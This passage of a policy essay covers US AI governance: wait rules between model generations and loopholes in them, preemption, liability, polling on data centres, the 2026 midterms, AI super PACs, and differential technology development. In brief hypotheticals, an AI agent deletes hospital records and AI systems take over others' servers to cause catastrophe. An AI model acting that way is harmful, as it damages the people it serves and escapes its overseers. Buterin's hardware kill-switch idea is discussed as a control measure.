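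The rule limits the number of steps but not their size. At the recent four-month doubling time, AI's time horizon doubles three times a year, becoming eight times as long. Four generations that each doubled it would make it 16 times as long, so a company could comply and still progress faster than the industry does now. But the rule would guarantee people some time to examine each large step before it helped produce another.

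Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The first delay is about as long as the wait, which makes sense because researchers would always be using a model that was two or three months old. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

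His estimate generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only "significant" ones. If a regulator compared each model only with the one before, a company could make 15 improvements of 5%, each too small to count, and end up with a model twice as good. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

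Several other things could get round the rule:

- The company could run more copies of its previous model while the new one waited, so progress would slow less than the count of generations suggests.
- It could declare a model finished to start the clock, then keep training it. A law would need to restart the wait after any large change.
- Safety work is exempt, so a company could label other research as safety work, the same weakness that Tech Trenches sees in Anthropic's 14-day rule.
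- If a company could sell a model during the wait, a rival could use it to build its own next model. Two companies could each avoid the delay by buying from the other, so the restriction would have to follow the model and not just its developer.
- Staff could learn a useful method from the new model during permitted safety work and apply it by hand. No record of computer use would show where they got the idea.
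- A developer in another country could ignore the rule altogether.

Embedded evaluators could catch some of this in the company's access records if they checked during the wait, before a forbidden experiment became part of the next training run. They could not stop ideas from spreading, but an occasional borrowed idea would undermine the wait much less than thousands of AI agents working continuously on the next model.

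### Whether federal law may displace state law

Amodei's outline would add to state laws, while many supporters of a national rule want it to replace them. When a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, this is called *preemption*. Congress can make its rule a *floor*, which lets states set stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which prevents that.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump issued Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. According to the National Law Review, it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some to a new AI Litigation Task Force, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026. It also told Commerce to withhold some federal broadband money from states with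 such laws. By May, Commerce's review and related proceedings at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were still stalled, and states were continuing to legislate.

In June, press reports suggested that the White House might offer technology firms some preemption if they backed a package of online safety bills. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the firms to refuse, mainly because it objected to the safety bills.

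The Great American AI Act draft would instead bar states from regulating how developers build AI for three years, while letting them regulate how people use it. In return, developers would face the federal audits and disclosures described above, which would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of its law on labelling AI content. The issues covered by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

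Three years is a long time to stop states from acting, because AI's time horizon would grow about 500-fold if it kept doubling every four months. A federal agency could update its rules as AI changed, but only within the powers Congress had given it.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It requires frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not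 agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before ending on 3 January 2027. Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it in the next House, which her party will control.

The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California required a test that Texas didn't, the developer would probably run it on every model, and California's legislators would in effect be making rules for Texans. California accepted a similar argument at home when it passed SB 53, which prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

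Amodei nonetheless wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier safety, though he would accept national rules on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. A floor lets states respond when Congress is slow, and the states have moved first. But a floor can be hard to apply. If a federal law required tougher audits than New York's but allowed 15 days to report an incident instead of New York's 72 hours, a judge would need to know whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Comparing them one duty at a time would keep New York's deadline.

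The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's legislative proposal sets out preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the new federal system would need. Such a law could end state rules on its first day, while the federal tests meant to replace them might be years away. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until a working federal replacement is ready.

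### Why liability should remain

Amodei also insists that following a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Companies would pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. Some companies would prefer a *safe harbour*, which would shield them from lawsuits if they complied. SB 813 doesn't provide one. A court may consider that a developer passed an approved audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

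The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why it can make sense to have both regulation and liability. Regulation can prevent harm that is too large for a company to pay for, or that victims can't trace to whoever caused it. Liability gives a company a reason to act on what it knows and the regulator doesn't. Suppose a developer passes every required test for biological and cyber risks, then discovers that its agent sometimes deletes hospital records. If passing the tests gave it a safe harbour from liability, it might save money by ignoring the fault. Otherwise, it would have to weigh the cost of a repair against the damages it might owe to patients.

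Disclosure laws can help with such lawsuits. Patients would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Published risk assessments, incident reports and audits would help their lawyers work out where to look. But having to publish these documents would also make the company's lawyers nervous about what it writes down, so a law that keeps liability should punish companies for leaving out risks they know about.

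## Public opinion, elections and political money

Congress would have to pass most of these laws, and most Americans seem to want it to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58% of American adults worry the government won't go far enough in regulating AI. But a majority can want a law for years without getting it, especially if few of those people would change their vote over it.

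### Fear, rules and sacrifice

People who fear AI may not want any particular rule, and those who do want rules may not be willing to give up much for them. Fear is the easiest of these attitudes to measure. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 63% of American voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 14% were more excited. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea.

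Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, called more regulation of AI one of the few issues with similar support in both parties in the United States.

Few pollsters ask what people would give up for AI rules. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,100 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But slower AI is hardly a sacrifice for someone who dislikes AI. A harder question would specify a loss, such as waiting two more years for a cancer drug. Support for the rules would probably fall, because medical research was the only one of 13 areas where Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, according to the Annenberg Public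 Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

### Pictures of the future and the rules they suggest

Voters who worry about AI rarely have a specific policy in mind, such as a compute threshold. Specific proposals come from people with a more definite picture of the future. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) studied how these pictures shape their proposals. They read one manifesto from each of three groups: *The Problem* by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They compared how the texts describe the future, who gains and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

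MIRI asks for a halt to AI or very strict control of it because it fears extinction, while Andreessen rejects regulation because he fears stagnation. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a system that would harm them, even if it works. A 15-day deadline for incident reports will seem trivial to someone who expects extinction and a nuisance to someone who expects abundance. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such stories about the future crowd out more pragmatic rules.

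Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and its three texts can't represent everyone who writes about AI. Their method can link a text's picture of AI to its proposals, but it can't show that any lawmaker acted on them. They also claim that all three stories treat AI's course as predetermined, which fits the texts poorly, since each one urges people to change that course. Electricity bills mattered a good deal more to voters in 2026 than the main subjects of the three manifestos did.

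### Why people oppose data centres

In early September 2026, The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they generally supported or opposed building data centres for AI in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed and 34% were in favour. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 split almost evenly, while Democratic voters opposed construction by 75% to 18%. Limits on data centres had 56% support, compared with 38% for a total ban.

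Voter support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

Most of the evidence suggests that opposition to data centres reflects environmental and cost concerns more than a turn against AI. In April, Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI and told others only that they store and process data. Opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second. Annenberg found that opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points after March, while views of AI and its regulation hardly moved. In the Times/Siena poll, 32% gave water or the environment as their biggest worry and 18% gave a general distrust or dislike of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*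 (2026), a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August, found that half thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January.

Local opposition is harder to measure. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July poll by Politico and Public First in which only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that a month later, 52% of Republicans opposed one in their community. Opinion may have shifted, but a gap this large is probably partly due to differences in the question wording and answer options.

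### A brake that nobody designed as AI policy

More than 530 counties and municipalities have acted on these views by restricting or banning data centres, according to figures from the research service Heatmap Pro, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities. An opinion article in The Brussels Times says local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

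"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed in its first count, published in 2025. A data centre can still be built if its permit comes a year late, and some of the blocked projects would never have opened anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that developers in Texas have asked to connect about 200 gigawatts of new demand, more than twice the grid's record peak of about 85.5 gigawatts.

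The effect on frontier models is probably small so far. A frontier training run needs only one large site or a few linked ones, and the richest companies can outbid everyone else for scarce computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. By that estimate, if local opposition left the American laboratories with a tenth less compute than they would have had, it would set them back about two weeks. Losing a quarter would set them back about six weeks, the same length as the delay Anthropic chose for itself. The setback would grow if the shortage got worse each year, and it would mostly affect later models because large sites take years to build.

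A town that bans data centres to protect its water isn't steering AI, though some of its voters may hope to, because the ban applies equally to running a hospital's scheduling software and training Claude's successor. Companies couldn't get the ban lifted by doing more safety testing. They can also build in another state or abroad, where American inspectors would find it harder to check how the chips were being used. Still, opponents of data centres have made more companies change their plans than the White House Accord is known to have done.

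### The midterms and the exit poll

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to halt approvals of data centres until the legislature passed protections. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from Jon Husted after attacking Husted's support for data centres.

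Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in that poll called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. Broadband Breakfast adds that AI and data centres, at a combined 56%, came last of five issues, behind corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

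Other polls suggest the issue was minor. In an October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1% of votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). These results are compatible, because a voter could call all five of NBC's issues crucial but name only one as the most important.

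An exit poll is good evidence of who voted for whom and what they say mattered to them, but it can't establish what would have happened without the issue. The 56% also includes people who like data centres, and it treats AI and data centres as one issue, so a voter angry about her electricity bill counts the same as one who fears superintelligence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

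Research in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Their opposition may have influenced their vote, but some may have adopted it from a candidate they already liked. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that Democrats used the issue most in districts where they expected to struggle.

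Local ballot measures are better evidence because each covers a single issue. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests. Voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Measures reached the ballot only where someone cared enough to put them there, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. The results amount to a strong mandate for local control over large buildings, but none of the measures addressed whether a company should wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one.

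### Money in the primaries

Money has more influence on issues that sway few votes. Suppose 70% of voters want stricter AI rules and 15% want looser ones, but only one in a hundred on either side would switch candidates over it. A politician who sides with the 15% loses about half a percentage point of the vote. A few million dollars of advertising could easily make up for that in a low-turnout primary.

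*Super PACs* are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest one favouring lighter AI rules, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants one national framework in place of differing state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. The network also includes a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, so the filings can't fully account for the money.

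Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So AI companies and their investors paid for much of the campaigning on both sides. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes industry-backed candidates.

The table lists some of the larger efforts, drawn from Scripps News; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026); and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

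| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Over $8 million against him from Leading the Future's network | Lost his primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee | Lost her Senate seat |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 for him from Leading the Future's Republican arm; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
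| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him from Leading the Future's network | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from a Public First committee | Won her primary |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

A committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates already expected to win, and it lost most of its competitive races in November. HR NEWS, citing The Intercept's analysis of federal records, reports that the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

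Voters in these races may not have known that AI was at stake. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Voters persuaded by an advertisement about immigration were not endorsing a national AI framework.

The spending may have its greatest effect on politicians it didn't target. Bores had backed AI regulation as a New York legislator, and others who watched him lose might avoid the subject rather than risk $8 million of attacks. Campaign finance filings can't measure this effect. The November results may have weakened the threat, though, and Brockman had already backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

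### Committees, the Senate and the veto

Democrats arrive in January unusually interested in AI. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will help write bills but can't bring them to a vote.

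Committee chairs have much more power. They control hearings, can usually issue subpoenas and decide which bills go forward, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. Several can claim jurisdiction over AI. The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while Zoe Lofgren, who is set to chair the Science Committee, names AI among her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The Judiciary Committee would expect a say on liability, and Foreign Affairs on chip exports. A broad AI bill might need all four committees to cooperate.

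A *select committee*, which the House creates for one subject, could bring the work together. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' nominee for Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of it.

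The House had a similar fight over climate change in 2007. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee, the chair of Energy and Commerce objected, and the new committee got no power to write laws. Its chair, Ed Markey, later co-wrote a major climate bill that went through Energy and Commerce, passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate. A select committee on AI with the same limits could hold useful hearings, but the existing chairs would still decide whether to act on its ideas.

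Hearings are also easier than laws. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program, built by one of Jeffries's staff, that in September recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so its advice isn't evidence of his plans. The advice was still shrewd, because a hearing needs no Republican votes. Some hearing time will go to Nvidia. Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November in a scandal that raised questions about chip sales to China, and he returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Jeffries has promised a "wide-ranging investigation", according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

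A bill that gets through committee will usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. It will then need the signature of a president who has refused to slow AI down. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

Lawmakers can make a veto more awkward by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress passes every year. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. But the chip limits have more bipartisan support than rules on training frontier models have so far.

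State governments can act without any of these votes in Washington, at least until Congress preempts them. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Many of the winners promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance.

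## Changing what is built instead of how fast

A president who refuses to slow AI down might still sign a budget that pays for vaccines, secure software or better tools for nurses. Such spending can change which technologies arrive first, and it doesn't require Congress to agree on how fast AI should advance.

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. *Differential technological development* quotes his later wording, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) puts more weight on relative timing. A protective technology may reduce the risk from a dangerous one or safely replace it, as low-emission energy does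 for coal.

The idea may be very old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who hoped to make wars of conquest impractical by talking rulers out of attacking their neighbours and teaching threatened cities how to defend themselves. This didn't work for long, and by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals.

### Vaccines before viruses

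Suppose AI will make it easy to design a dangerous virus in ten years, but good early detection and fast vaccines are fifteen years away. People will spend five years without protection. A five-year pause on all research would delay both dates and leave the gap unchanged. Bringing the defences forward by five years would close the gap, and so would delaying only the design tools by five years.

A sensible order would start with sensors that find new viruses in sewage and indoor air, then add factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Firms that make DNA to order would learn to screen for dangerous sequences. Developers would release the best design tools to everybody only after these steps. The world has already departed somewhat from this order, since by 2023 a customer could email a genetic sequence to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days.

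The defences also work better together. If each infected person would infect an average of three others, and 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing. If cleaner indoor air also halves transmission, the average falls to 0.6 and the epidemic dies out.

This strategy is less demanding for a society than giving up a technology. Someone who agrees with Mechanize that people will eventually build every feasible technology can still care which ones come first. But planners have to know which technologies are protective, and some are both protective and dangerous. A method for predicting how a virus will mutate would help both vaccine makers and weapon designers.

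### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a broader philosophy on this idea in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He thinks even a decade's delay to technology is extremely harmful and that American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he denies that maximising profit will lead people to the right inventions. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to save it.

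Buterin calls his alternative *d/acc*, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It favours technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful protector. If browsers can detect scams, for example, governments have less reason to police what people post. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep power in its cantons.

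Mountains can shelter a dictator too, and strong encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify. His preference for decentralisation is still a useful test of defensive projects. For example, a camera on every street might prevent crimes but also make it much easier for a bad government to stay in power.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that air filters and better vaccines might take decades while superintelligence might arrive in a few years, so people also have to slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded with two policies. The first is legal liability, including for anyone whose equipment an AI system takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and laboratory a strong reason to secure its computers, but it would also be harsh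 on victims. If OpenAI's agents had gone on to cause a catastrophe from Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face would have been partly liable.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies provide signatures each week. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could switch off only a rival's machines. But although Buterin distrusts central control, this would create a lot of it. If all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop nearly all the industrial AI in the world, including systems that hospitals rely on.

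### Buterin and Verdon

On 25 March 2026, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, hosted a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of effective accelerationism. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) centres on whether anyone can steer acceleration. Both men want technology to advance and object to a few companies or governments controlling AI.

They disagree about how to prevent that. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards could let less scrupulous people get ahead. Buterin wants to choose which technologies to accelerate, and favours encryption and other tools that protect individuals. The article makes the good objection that cryptographic tools don't change who owns the chips. This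 objection applies equally to Verdon, because several years of fierce competition have left most of those chips with a handful of companies.

They also differ over delay. Buterin said that reaching *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. Coinlive reports that he thought a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year one unacceptable. By Bostrom's figures, about 250 million people would die during those four years. If AI could have saved them all, then on a simple calculation the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about three percentage points to break even for people now alive. Buterin seems to think it would, though he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

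### When productivity raises wages

A society might want more of other things besides defence. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson focus mainly on work. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they criticise what they call the *productivity bandwagon*, the belief that when technology makes firms more productive, wages rise too. They say this happens only under certain conditions.

One condition is that new machines make an *additional* worker more valuable. Suppose a factory's ten workers produce $1 million of goods a year, and the owner installs machines that let two workers produce $1.5 million. Output per worker rises from $100,000 to $750,000, but a third worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Now suppose a new tool lets an electrician rewire three houses a week instead of two. If enough houses need rewiring, each additional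 electrician brings in 50% more than before, and firms compete to hire them.

The other condition is that workers have enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains. In Britain, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. Other historians dispute his wage figures, but most agree that ordinary workers waited a long time to gain much from the first factories.

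Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that societies should direct AI toward helping workers more than replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an example of such help, following about 5,000 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI system that suggested replies. With the system, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. New agents improved by roughly twice as much, while the most skilled gained little.

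### Taxes, research and public purchases

Acemoglu and Johnson think American tax law pushes firms to automate too much. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a task that costs $100 in wages before tax costs the firm $125 after tax, while doing it by machine costs $110 before tax and $115.50 after. The firm buys the machine, even though it uses $10 more in resources. Acemoglu and Johnson would make the two tax rates more equal.

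In a 2023 policy paper with their MIT colleague David Autor, they also proposed public funding for research on tools that complement workers. Governments pay for much of health care and education, so they could buy AI that helps nurses and teachers and refuse products meant mainly to replace them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want a group of experts inside government to advise on these purchases. Their job would be hard, because a company can call almost any product an "assistant", and a school might use one that does help teachers as an excuse to hire fewer of them.

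Mechanize's founders reply that tools for workers can only delay full automation. The customer-support system is some evidence for their view, because it learned from the best agents' conversations, and a later version could use the same records to answer customers by itself.

How much Acemoglu and Johnson's policies matter depends on how cheap the replacement for a worker becomes. Suppose an assisted worker does a job for $30 an hour and an AI system does it for $28. A subsidy of just over $2 keeps the worker employed. If the system's price falls to $1, the subsidy has to exceed $29, nearly the whole wage. A tax break can influence a close decision, but it can't offset a large fall in the price of machines for long. If full automation is only a few years off, the policies would mostly delay workers' replacement. If it is decades off, or if people remain better than machines at some parts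 of most jobs, the policies could affect a whole generation's earnings.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Every plan described so far depends on governments being able to redirect inventors. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin does not say which changes to markets would do this, and offered carbon pricing as a comparison. Economists have good evidence on something close to a carbon price.

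In 2016, Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues published a study of how fuel prices affect invention in the car industry. They collected patents from more than 3,400 companies and individual inventors, and classed those on electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on the internal combustion engine as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only those whose owners had sought protection in the United States, Europe and Japan.

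Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of taxes, and car makers depend on different national markets. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each firm, weighted by where the firm had sought patents before 1986. They examined whether a firm's patenting changed relative to other firms in the same years when its average price rose. This comparison helps separate the effect of fuel prices from anything that affected all car makers at once, such as better batteries.

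When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm with 100 clean and 300 dirty patents would instead have about 110 and 282. Its total would hardly change, so the higher price would mostly redirect its inventors.

Firms also tended to keep producing the same kinds of inventions as before. A company with many engine patents went on to produce more of them, especially if its inventors worked near others doing the same. A temporary push can therefore have lasting effects, as in Arthur's model, but it first has to overcome a long history of dirty invention. In a simulation, Aghion and colleagues found that fuel prices would have had to be about 40% higher than in 2005 for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock within fifteen years.

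This is an unusually strong study, though not an experiment. Firms that expected strict pollution rules in their main markets might have changed what they developed anyway, and Aghion and colleagues could only partly account for that. The study also measures patents rather than sales, and a company can file many patents for electric vehicles while it keeps selling petrol ones.

### Germany and the price of solar panels

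Buterin's main example of deliberate redirection is solar power. He argues that cheap panels were not inevitable, and that decades of public concern about the climate persuaded engineers to work on them and governments to fund them. In Germany, a law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they fed into the grid, several times what households paid for electricity. The rate was guaranteed for twenty years and funded through electricity bills. By the end of 2010 Germany had over 40% of the world's solar capacity, despite getting relatively little sun. Panel prices then fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

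The timing suggests that the German policy made solar panels cheaper, but their price had already fallen by more than 90% between 1976 and 2000. Over the long run, the price has fallen by about 20% each time total installed capacity worldwide has doubled. At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts, including 17 in Germany. Without the German panels, the total would have been about 23 gigawatts, and by this rule the price would have been only about 20% higher.

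That estimate is probably too low. Chinese companies built huge factories partly to sell to Germany, and their larger output lowered prices for everyone afterwards. But the rule may overstate what buyers contribute, because cheaper panels also lead people to install more of them. A shortage of refined silicon kept prices high for several years while German demand was booming, and prices dropped once new silicon plants opened. Chinese local governments also helped manufacturers with cheap land and loans.

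Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate these causes in 2018. They estimated that policies that expanded the market, across all countries, accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Public research accounted for some of the rest. The 60% figure is an informed estimate that depends on an engineering model of what makes a panel expensive. Government policy surely caused a large part of the fall, but nobody can say how much of it Germany's law caused.

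Germans may have overpaid for solar power. Manuel Frondel and colleagues put the extra cost of the panels installed between 2000 and 2010 at more than €50 billion. Most of the benefit has gone to people in other countries, who now buy cheap panels without having paid for the expensive ones. The policy was generous to them, but governments tend to spend too little on such policies because so much of the benefit goes abroad.

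The subsidy for solar power could end once panels were cheap enough to sell without it. A subsidy for worker-assisting AI might always be needed, because the AI that competes with workers is getting cheaper too.

### General models and the order of access

Sandbrink and colleagues consider AI one of the most promising places to apply differential technology development, but it is also one of the most awkward, because the same model can be used to protect people or to attack them. A fuel tax works well because a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon, whereas an hour of computing could go towards finding a security flaw that someone then repairs or one that someone exploits. A tax on compute would make both uses more expensive, so it would change AI's pace much more than its direction.

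Governments can still influence who uses a model first. Suppose a model can find 500 flaws in a hospital's software. If the hospital and a criminal gang get the model on the same day, the gang needs only one flaw that the hospital hasn't yet repaired. If the hospital gets it three months earlier and repairs all 500, the model won't help the gang find a way in. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities could give defenders this kind of head start if enough of them are among the early users.

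Hospitals often take months to install a software fix, and the next model may find another 500 flaws. Early access also means a company or an agency chooses who counts as a defender, which is the sort of central control Buterin wants to avoid. A head start for defenders is worth less in biology, because governments would have to build sensors and vaccine factories, which takes much longer than updating software.

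### Small budgets and large ones

Private money may also overwhelm government spending, since no plausible public research budget will match what AI companies spend on making models more capable. In 2023 the British government gave its new AI safety taskforce £100 million. Anthropic raised more than 600 times that amount by selling shares in November 2026.

Governments may be able to redirect AI research without paying for it. Fuel taxes redirected car makers' own research money and raised revenue. If AI companies together spend $50 billion a year on research, a liability rule that moves 1% of it to safety would redirect $500 million a year. Public money can also fund work that companies neglect because they can't sell it, such as testing the air in schools for new viruses. A few small companies do want to sell protection. Before its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours told listeners that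 the investor Entrepreneur First runs a programme called def/acc for people who want to start such companies.

### When safety work makes AI stronger

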